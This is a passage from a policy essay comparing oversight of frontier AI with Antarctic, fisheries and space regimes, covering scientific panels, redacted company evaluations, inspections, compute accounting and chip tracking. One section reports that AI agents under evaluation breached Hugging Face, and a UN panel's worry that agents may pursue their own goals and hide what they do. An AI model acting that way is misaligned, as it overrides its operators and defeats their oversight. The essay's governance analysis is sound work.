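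Negotiators responded to disputes of this kind in the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, which requires states to be more cautious when information is uncertain and forbids them to use a lack of adequate science as a reason for postponing conservation measures. States can still dispute a stock assessment, but the rule makes doubt a weaker excuse for doing nothing. A similar rule for AI would need a decision-making body, and neither of the two international assessments of AI is attached to one.

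### Two international assessments of AI

The older of the two is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Independent experts summarise existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers can reduce them. On its page *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the UK science ministry (DSIT) calls the interim edition the first international effort of its kind. The first full edition followed in January 2025, before a summit in France. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that, at a session on the report in February 2026, Bengio named autonomous agents as a key emerging risk because they can work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet. An incident that summer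 involved agents of this kind.

The UN General Assembly created the second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The panel sets out its mandate in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for its first brief. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, along with shorter briefs on urgent topics. The UN does not review or approve the findings. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Because he is a leading figure in both assessments, governments should be slow to treat agreement between them as independent confirmation. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, much as openness during the Geophysical Year did not extend to rocketry.

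The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security and human rights. It mainly warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. According to Business Standard (2026), it estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Bengio said at the report's release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as Xinhua reported in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

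The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. The commons regimes offer two answers. The fisheries rule on uncertainty sets out how governments should act while they wait for better evidence. The founders of the Antarctic Treaty acted before they had such evidence, and in a way even before there was a threat, as Prince Albert II of Monaco writes in the foreword to *Science Diplomacy* (Berkman, Lang and colleagues, 2011). The panel can describe the dilemma to governments but has no mandate to recommend either answer.

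In September 2026 the panel issued its first brief, about a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had carried out the breach that summer. The panel concluded that lapses in basic cybersecurity had played a part, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals and conceal what they do. Although people stopped this incident, the panel thought they might not be able to stop a more capable system. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

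Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They would rather hold the company liable, which does not require settling a contested argument about catastrophe. They also question why the panel began with this case. The panel did acknowledge the security lapses, and both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless with a badly trained system. The criticism about the choice of case is harder to dismiss, because scientists influence what governments worry about by choosing what to investigate, even if every finding is correct.

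### Legitimacy and independence

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments tend to ignore scientists who work in complete isolation from them, but that scientists lose credibility if governments can edit their conclusions. In the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, experts assess the evidence and write the reports, while governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Each cycle takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive.

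The AI panel's founders designed it to be more independent and to work faster. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep out pressure from technology companies, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

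Developing countries had good reason to ask for a say. Few of them have frontier developers or testing institutes, so they depend on other people's evidence, and they are more likely to trust a panel with members from every region than a report from a summit led by a few rich countries. Having the General Assembly appoint the panel meets part of that concern. Having governments approve the text would add more legitimacy, but the delay would be a serious drawback for a subject that moves this fast. If the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would double between ten and eighteen times during a six-year cycle.

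In the commons regimes, scientists seem to give up some independence in return for influence over decisions. CCAMLR's Scientific Committee consists of national representatives, and its advice leads directly to binding catch limits, but a single delegation can hold up that advice. SCAR is more independent, but governments can ignore it. No binding decision currently depends on the AI panel's findings, so line-by-line approval would gain governments little and take up a lot of the panel's time. If states later attach a duty to the findings, such as mandatory testing when the panel reports a new danger, they will want more control over how the panel reaches those findings.

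The lack of settled procedures is a more immediate weakness. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and, in Oweke's account, adopted a vague resolution that does not say how the panel should make its rules. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and how experts prepare reports. Oweke also notes that the AI panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. If the panel published rules on how it chooses topics and when members with industry jobs must step aside, it would answer some of its critics without giving any government a veto.

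### The evidence that companies hold

The panel's task is to synthesise existing research, but companies do not publish much of the most important evidence about frontier models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got closer to that evidence than most outsiders when it studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use.

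In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as high. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could accelerate other developers.

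The agreement gave METR some protection by letting it publish its main conclusions and say whether they relied on redacted material. A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, which Bot Mutiny says included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR could examine only what Anthropic agreed to show, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

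Redaction is not always this damaging. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies go rogue. Apart from exceptions that the report identifies, they withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. The later study was more sensitive because evidence about the speed of AI research is also evidence about how to do it faster.

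The missing evidence is also needed to judge whether a company has crossed its own capability thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. CCAMLR's scientists could check a similar disagreement about a fishery against the catch data, but outsiders cannot check this one against the underlying evidence.

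The British parliament has now run into the same obstacle. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report in November. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, wrote that day that a case against publication does not rule out confidential disclosure, and asked for a copy by 11 December. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise be no report. As long as access is voluntary, he has a point, because a company that dislikes an evaluator's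 terms can decline the next study.

### Reporting duties on fishing vessels

Fishing companies have secrets too, since a competitor can profit from knowing where a vessel found its fish. The Fish Stocks Agreement deals with this by separating disclosure to scientists from disclosure to the public. Flag states must collect and check catch and effort data from their vessels, then share the data through the regional fisheries organisations, which keep the detailed records confidential. In the western and central Pacific, the tuna commission publishes catch figures only when they combine data from at least three vessels, but the scientists who assess the stock can work with more detailed records.

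Reporting is also a condition of fishing. Skippers have no right to withhold parts of their catch data, and if a member's reports to CCAMLR stay overdue, the secretariat can close the fishery to that member's vessels. METR, by contrast, negotiated its access at Anthropic and could not make the company's next training run conditional on the company's answers.

Required reports can still be false. Between 1948 and 1973, Soviet fleets killed more than 48,000 humpback whales in the southern hemisphere and reported 2,710. Whaling scientists worked with the false figures for decades, until Russian scientists revealed the real ones in the 1990s. Such fraud became harder after 1972, when whaling nations began to place observers on one another's ships. Company reports on AI would need a similar outside check, because a developer can also choose which test results to record.

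The AI counterpart would be a regular report in a fixed format, covering training compute, the test scores of unreleased models and the share of research done by AI. Developers would have to file it with their own government as a condition of training large models. The government would then pass it to a small international group of scientists, who could read the details but publish only combined figures.

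This arrangement would work less well for frontier AI. A total for thousands of fishing vessels hides each vessel's figures, but there are so few frontier developers that a total might let each company work out a good deal about the others. A leak would also do more lasting harm. Rivals who learn a training method can use it indefinitely, whereas revealing the location of a fishing ground may spoil only a season. A government may also see the leak of a training method as damaging to national security.

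Fisheries scientists also have a common unit, the tonne, while AI researchers have nothing as settled. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's test scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure ranged from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the data. Even with every developer's scores, an international body would need an agreed method of analysis before it could tell governments how much progress had sped up.

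## Inspection of one state's sites by another

A report on a training run, like a report on a fishing catch, needs an outside check, and the most direct check is to send an inspector. The Antarctic Treaty, the Outer Space Treaty and the 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement all give states a right to inspect, but on different terms.

### Three rights to inspect

| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Fish Stocks Agreement, Articles 21 and 22 |
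|---|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Observers whom a Consultative Party appoints from its own nationals | Representatives of any other party, on a basis of reciprocity | Inspectors from a party that belongs to the fisheries organisation for the area |
| What they may see | All areas, stations and equipment, plus ships and aircraft while they load or unload | Stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but nothing in orbit | Another party's fishing vessels on the high seas, with their licences, gear, records and catch |
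| Notice | None for a visit, but other Consultative Parties must know the observers' names | "Reasonable advance notice" | None before boarding; inspectors notify the flag state as they board |
| What follows a finding | The article sets no procedure | The article sets no procedure | The flag state must respond within three working days |

States have almost no grounds for refusing an inspection of their Antarctic sites. The Antarctic Treaty gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time", and Consultative Parties may also fly over any area. The treaty requires each party to announce its expeditions, stations and any military personnel or equipment in advance, so observers know roughly what to expect. A state can inspect alone. William Muntean, a former State Department official, writes in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* that American negotiators insisted on this right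 because multinational inspections had gone badly during the Korean War.

Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty is weaker. Visitors must give notice so that the two states can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disrupting the facility. Notice makes sense on the Moon, where a botched arrival could kill people, but it also gives the host time to hide things. The article sets no minimum notice period and has no provision for consultations that drag on. Nobody has yet built a lunar station, so there is no real record of how the right works in practice.

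Boarding at sea has the most detailed procedure of the three. Under the United Nations agreement of 1995, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The inspectors show their credentials, notify the flag state and examine the vessel.
2. If they have clear grounds for believing that the vessel broke the rules, they secure the evidence and promptly tell the flag state.
3. The flag state has three working days either to take up the case itself or to authorise the inspecting state to investigate.
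4. If the violation looks serious and the flag state does nothing, the inspectors may stay on board and have the master bring the vessel to a suitable port.

Serious violations include fishing without a licence, keeping false catch records and hiding evidence. If a master refuses to let inspectors board, the flag state must order the master to comply and, if the master still refuses, suspend the vessel's permission to fish.

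China reads these powers narrowly. In a declaration that the legal database i-law reproduces, it says an inspecting state acting with the flag state's permission may do only what that permission specifies. Inspection also works only if the vessel stops. In August 2022 a US Coast Guard cutter tried to inspect Chinese squid vessels in the eastern Pacific, and several sailed away.

### Sixty years of Antarctic inspections

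New Zealand carried out the first Antarctic inspection in 1963, at two American stations. The United States followed in 1964 with inspections that included two Soviet stations. The chief American negotiator had told the Senate that inspections would provide practical experience for later arms control agreements. The American government also took care not to seem hostile. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the first American team that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there.

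Muntean counts 60 inspections up to February 2020, using the Antarctic Treaty secretariat's figures. *The utility of inspections* (Harding, Strachan and Innes, 2016) gives a total of 386, probably because one inspection can cover many sites. Australia inspected French facilities in December 2023. In January 2026 the United States visited stations belonging to Australia, China and India, among others, according to the communiqué of that year's Consultative Meeting (The World and Japan Database, 2026).

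A few states carry out most of the inspections, because each one takes ships or aircraft and weeks of officials' time. Muntean counts 17 inspections by the United States, the most of any country. The United Kingdom has made eight but has covered 138 sites. Participation has widened from 12 countries in the treaty's first three decades to 22 in the next three. China has carried out two inspections, in 1990 and 2015, and Russia joined the United States for two in 2012. States with territorial claims tend to inspect the area they claim, and Argentina and Chile have never inspected anywhere else.

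This leaves large gaps. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) lists more than thirty facilities that no state had ever inspected. Most were small or seasonal, but they included Progress, a year-round Russian station opened in 1989. No one inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station from 1995 to 2023, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections*. Sites that are easier to reach get more attention than they need. In early 2020, Australian and American teams inspected the same South Korean and Chinese stations within weeks of each other. South Korea had already complained about such repetition in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Rethinking Antarctic Treaty inspections; patterns, uses and scopes for improvements* (2016), which found that repeat visits revealed little new.

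The inspectors have mostly found compliance. The American team that Muntean led in 2020 gave its first station about 36 hours' notice, as a courtesy and for safety. The team saw every part of the three stations it visited and found no weapons or military equipment. Two of the stations had military personnel, whom the treaty permits if they support science or other peaceful work. The Australian team had equally free access that season, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Travel 10 000km across Antarctica by podcast* recounts, and judged the sites compliant with the treaty's fundamental requirements. But RAND's *Arctic Governance Is in Trouble. The Antarctic Could Be Next* (2022) cites inspections that found environmental and procedural violations at Chinese stations, and notes that a state can do little about a breach beyond diplomacy.

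There is less evidence that inspections change what states do. The American team urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its new station on Inexpressible Island, and China did so in October 2021. The inspection may have helped, although China was already required to file the evaluation.

At a 2014 meeting, nine countries led by the United Kingdom presented a review of ten years of inspection reports, covering more than fifty Antarctic stations, and proposed that states explain what they had done about the criticisms. Some governments objected that compulsory replies would infringe their sovereignty, according to *Failing to learn from inspections* (2015), an editorial in *Antarctic Science*. The meeting did not adopt even modest suggestions, such as installing fire alarms and sharing power supplies, and agreed on little more than a searchable archive of reports.

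An inspection report is only the opinion of the state that wrote it. The Madrid Protocol also lets the Consultative Meeting appoint its own observers, whose criticisms would be harder to dismiss as one rival's view of another, but as of 2017 the Meeting had never done so.

### Mutual assurance

The best case for the Antarctic system is that it reassures states, even if inspections never find a violation. In *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026), Press, a former director of the Australian Antarctic Division, and McGee, a law professor, argue that reporting and inspection together give states "mutual assurance" that the others are keeping the core rules. A government may be willing to keep its soldiers and weapons out of Antarctica but fear that a rival will gain an advantage by bringing them. Inspections reduce that fear, so the government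 has less reason to prepare a violation of its own. A visit that finds nothing is therefore useful, provided that the host could not easily have hidden a violation.

Press and McGee acknowledge that inspectors have never reached some facilities and usually give advance warning to those they visit. They recommend fuller reporting and more inspection from the air, which would also help states that lack ships and aircraft in Antarctica. Without an accurate declaration, inspectors have nothing to compare a station with. According to CSIS, only 10 of the 29 Consultative Parties filed an annual report in each of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party reported its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it.

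Critics also doubt that inspectors would recognise a modern violation. In The Strategist's *Is Antarctica demilitarised?* (2013), the security scholar Sam Bateman points out that civilian scientists can do military research, and that an Antarctic ground station can help to control satellites used in war. He describes Kunlun, a Chinese station high on the inland ice, as ideally placed to intercept satellite signals. Four years later, nobody had yet inspected Kunlun. *Challenges to Substantive Demilitarisation in the Antarctic Treaty Area* (2020) notes that the treaty defines neither "measures of a military nature" nor "peaceful purposes", which makes violations harder to identify.

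Press and McGee mention the criticism about dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, but decline to debate it. This criticism limits their argument considerably. An inspection can reassure other states that a station has no missile launcher, because a visitor would recognise one, but a satellite dish looks the same whether it is receiving weather data or intercepting military signals. Inspectors of data centres would face this problem at almost every site.

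### Who would inspect AI facilities

Arms control treaties have used both inspectors from rival governments and inspectors from an international body. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the two using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and on an international body's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used an international body's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. The paper suggests that they did so more often because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

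They conclude from this that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. The figures only partly support that conclusion, because they show what negotiators chose and not which inspections worked. More than half of the multilateral cases did not use institutional inspectors, and the Antarctic Treaty usually doesn't either. The first serious agreement on frontier AI may also include only the United States and China, and states with bilateral treaties have nearly always inspected each other.

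Bilateral inspection can be very intrusive. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But inspection can end when relations worsen. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

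The Uppsala proposal has three layers:

1. A global network would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud computing, with some data that companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or at a government's request.
3. An unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger a special inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

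The third layer responds to a known weakness of inspections that a state must request. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no party has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states are reluctant to accuse a violator backed by a great power. With an automatic trigger, no state would have to make the accusation, but the trigger would need data that the host could not easily falsify and a threshold that legitimate projects did not routinely cross.

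They also identify three points where the comparison with arms control fails, the first of which is dual use. Sarin has no civilian purpose, but AI chips do, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some older procedures never required.

Pay also differs. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Of the three differences, this looks the easiest to fix. The chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about a thousandth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. But higher pay would not stop inspectors from later joining the companies they had inspected.

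The last difference is how fast the technology changes. The chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while the researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Procedures for counting chips should last longer than those for testing models.

### What inspectors could establish in a data centre

Inspectors could check the hardware most reliably. They could count the chips, identify the type and compare serial numbers with the operator's declaration. From this they could estimate the most training compute that the site could have supplied over a given period:

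C = N × r × u × t

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, r the operations each chip can perform per second, u the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and t the time in seconds. A site with 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and that achieve 40 percent of that speed, would perform roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations in thirty days (about 2.6 million seconds). This is the European Union's threshold. Inspectors who found a tenth as many chips could rule out a run of that size at that site in that month, but not one spread over ten such sites or ten months.

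Power records would show how hard the chips had been working. A large training run tends to keep thousands of them busy around the clock for weeks, while the load from a service that answers users' questions usually varies with the time of day. Reinforcement learning has made this difference less clear. In it, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so much of the computing goes into generating text, as it does when the model serves customers. An operator could also run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern.

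Logs are more informative, because they record which job ran on which chips and when, but they are also easier to fake than a hall full of hardware. Inspectors could compare them with the power records, or pick a short stretch of a training run at random and repeat it. They would start from the copy of the model saved at the beginning of that stretch, train it on the recorded data, and check whether the result closely matched the next saved copy. A close match would be strong evidence that the log was genuine, but inspectors would need access to the model's weights and training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

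Test records would show whether a developer had run the safety tests it reported and what it did with the results. Inspectors could rerun some tests on site, preferably with questions the developer had not seen. They would have a clear finding if the model showed a dangerous ability missing from the developer's report, but they could not certify the model as safe just because no such ability appeared.

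Even a thorough visit would miss some things. Inspectors can examine only the sites they know about, so finding undeclared ones would require remote tracking of chips and power. They also cannot prove that nobody has copied a model's weights to drives in another building. Advance notice matters more than it does in Antarctica, because an operator can stop a computing job and delete the files in minutes, while a state cannot dismantle a station in 36 hours. Short-notice visits would therefore work only if the operator had to keep logs that it could not alter without leaving a trace.

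### Trade secrets and military use

An Antarctic observer is a national of the inspecting state. If AI inspections worked the same way, Chinese and American officials could enter data centres run by each other's developers at any time. Either government would probably regard this as espionage, with some reason, because an inspector skilled enough to understand a training method could take the idea home. Using international staff would reduce that risk but not remove it, since they could also pass what they learned to their home countries.

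Other industries have resisted inspection for the same reason. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concern about proprietary information. The convention has no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors revealed it. Wasil and colleagues expect states to accept more transparency about AI as their perception of the risks grows.

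The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a compromise called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, while inspectors can still take chemical samples. In a data centre, logging off the computers would remove most of the evidence. Inspectors of AI would need some equivalent of the sample, such as a test that runs on the developer's own machines and gives inspectors only the kind of result both sides have agreed to share. Inspectors would have to trust the test software, so both sides would need to examine it beforehand.

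Military work is harder to accommodate in an inspection regime for AI. The Antarctic Treaty bans military activity, so a host that complies has few military secrets at its stations. No such ban applies to AI, and armed forces and intelligence agencies will not open their classified systems to foreigners. Under nuclear inspections, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states already keep their weapons sites closed and choose which civil facilities to offer to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar exemption for AI would let a government move a prohibited training run into an exempt building.

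The procedure for boarding vessels at sea would be a useful model for what happens after inspectors find a possible violation. The host government could have a fixed number of days to investigate, as a flag state does, and would keep control of the case as long as it acted. The final step, in which inspectors can have a fishing vessel taken to port, would have to change, because a data centre can't be moved and foreign officials have no authority to shut one down. Other governments would need to agree in advance on measures they could take from outside the country, such as suspending chip exports to the operator.

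Governments could start by practising inspections at sites that hold fewer secrets, such as publicly funded supercomputers, much as the United States hoped to do in Antarctica. Press and McGee believe that the Antarctic inspections helped prepare for more ambitious ones. Progress was slow, however, and the Soviet Union did not agree to resident American inspectors at Votkinsk until 1987, twenty-four years after New Zealand's first visit to the American stations.

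## Registers, tracking and incident reports

Between inspections, governments in the commons regimes learn about one another mostly from routine sources. Operators declare what they plan to do, equipment tracks what they do, outsiders compare the two, and someone publishes the results. Only fragments of this process exist for frontier AI.

### Declaring activities in advance

The Antarctic Treaty requires a government to notify the others before its own ships or nationals go to Antarctica and before any expedition sets out from its territory. Two governments may therefore have to report the same voyage, and if one leaves it out, the other's notice can reveal the omission. The parties file through a shared online system, but their record of filing annual reports is patchy, which suggests that a government risks little by leaving its entries blank.

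States mostly register space objects after launch. Under a 1975 convention, the launching state must send the United Nations an object's registration number, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". The only deadline is "as soon as practicable". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs has estimated that states register nearly nine in ten satellites and probes, a high rate for a rule with no penalty. But states deliberately keep the entries vague. Russia often registers a military satellite as carrying out tasks for its defence ministry, which meets the requirement but gives other states almost no information.

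The BBNJ Agreement adds a public website called the clearing-house mechanism. A government must notify it six months, or as early as possible, before its scientists collect marine genetic resources (organisms with potentially useful genes, such as deep-sea microbes) on the high seas. The clearing-house then issues an identifier that stays with the samples and data, so that others can trace a later product back to the expedition. According to IISD's *3rd Session of the Preparatory Commission* (2026), delegates were still discussing a draft roadmap for the system in the spring, so there is no record yet of how many governments use it.

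A similar identifier would suit AI. A government could issue one when a developer registers a large training run, and the developer would attach it to the finished model, its test results and any later incident report. It would be less useful for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can delete the identifier.

### Tracking ships and satellites

Fisheries authorities track their fleets with vessel monitoring systems. A sealed unit on board sends the vessel's position by satellite, typically every hour or two, and the public normally cannot see these data. Many ships also carry transponders for the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcast the ship's identity, position and speed by radio every few seconds so that other ships can avoid it. Satellites and shore stations also pick up these broadcasts, and AIS has become the main public source of data on ship movements.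 But the rules on which vessels must carry AIS vary by country, vessel size and activity, and a skipper can switch the transponder off or broadcast a false position.

Position data does not show what a vessel is catching, so some fisheries organisations put observers on board. CCAMLR requires one on every vessel that fishes for toothfish. The tuna commission for the western and central Pacific requires them on nearly all tropical purse seiners, which surround whole schools with a net. It requires observers to cover only 5 percent of longline fishing, where the vessels are smaller and far more numerous. The closest AI equivalent is METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, although a ship's observer stays for the whole voyage.

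Satellites are harder to hide than ships. The US military tracks tens of thousands of objects with radar and telescopes and publishes most of their orbits, whether or not a state has registered them. It leaves out many of its own secret satellites, but hobbyists find some of these and post their orbits online. In 2007 French officials said that their new radar, Graves, had found 20 to 30 satellites missing from the American catalogue. They hoped to use this to press Washington to stop publishing the orbits of French military satellites. When only one state can track everything in orbit, it controls what others know about the satellites there, and France's radar weakened that monopoly.

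### Comparing ship broadcasts with radar images

A tracking system's own data cannot show how much it misses. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) measured what AIS misses using satellite radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. Radar can detect ships at night and through cloud. Neural networks identified the vessels in the images and separated fishing boats from other ships. The researchers then compared these detections with 53 billion AIS positions and counted a vessel as "not publicly tracked" if it appeared in an image without a matching broadcast.

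Radar images showed about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, a little under half of them fishing. Between 72 and 76 percent of the industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 percent of other vessels. AIS tracking data omit these vessels and so suggest that Europe and Asia do about the same amount of fishing, but 70 percent of the fishing vessels in the radar images were in Asia. The world's highest density of fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019 was off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, but earlier maps had missed it.

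Many of these boats were probably legal. Some were not required to carry AIS, some may have reported to their own government through a vessel monitoring system, and satellites receive AIS broadcasts poorly in parts of Asia. The radar detected over 90 percent of vessels at least 50 metres long but only a little over 70 percent of those around 25 metres, and the radar satellites passed over a given place only about every six days.

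A later study by Seguin and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, similarly found that about two-thirds of the industrial fishing vessels in coastal marine protected areas between 2022 and 2024 were missing from AIS. Both studies mainly cover national waters. For the open ocean, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* combined radar and AIS data over almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian Oceans. It found that vessels that were not broadcasting fished in much the same places as those that were, and it found no sign of a large hidden fleet in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati.

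### Registers of chips and training runs

An AI register could list data centres or the chips inside them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer chips, because secret data centres may be hard to find and developers can increasingly link several sites into one training run. Chips also come from only a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them. Governments could number each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre. They can't do the same with fishing boats, because shipyards all over the world build them.

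Chips that manufacturers have already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. In the EU-threshold example, 10,000 chips can reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a month, so a million chips with the same performance would be enough for a hundred such runs at once. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch's catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the chips, though it covers only large sites that public sources can confirm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes checking declarations against several years of sales records, with international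 inspectors examining samples.

A few governments have also required reports of training runs. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training has reached or will reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports of runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and of very large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No treaty requires a government to share these reports with other states.

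Such a report cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. "Compute accounting" deals with this by asking whether a site had enough spare capacity for a hidden run. If the site could have performed C operations in a period, and outsiders have verified what it did with a share v of them, the unexplained remainder is

U = (1 − v) × C

A site passes if its unexplained operations are fewer than a prohibited run would use. If a site can supply 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month and outsiders verify 90 percent of its work, 10<sup>24</sup> operations remain unexplained. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for outright limits, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and this site would pass under all but the strictest. But a hidden run can last longer than a month. Over a year, the unexplained operations add up to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which exceeds the two lowest limits.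 To enforce the strictest limit over that period, outsiders would have to verify more than 99 percent of the site's work.

### Checking where a chip is

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server that sent the message is at most

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. Delays on the network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. This makes the method harder to fool than AIS, which relies on the position that the ship itself broadcasts. The weak point, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key with which the chip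 proves its identity. Anyone who extracts the key can have another device near the server answer in the chip's place.

The US Congress is considering a version of this in the Chip Security Act, a May 2025 bill that aims to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes the chipmaker Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

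The Chip Security Act may not lead to timed location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. If an operator knows when the auditors are coming, it can bring smuggled chips back for the day. The bill also covers only exported chips. China would hardly accept a treaty under which American officials track chips in other countries while nobody tracks those in the United States.

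### Finding data centres that nobody declared

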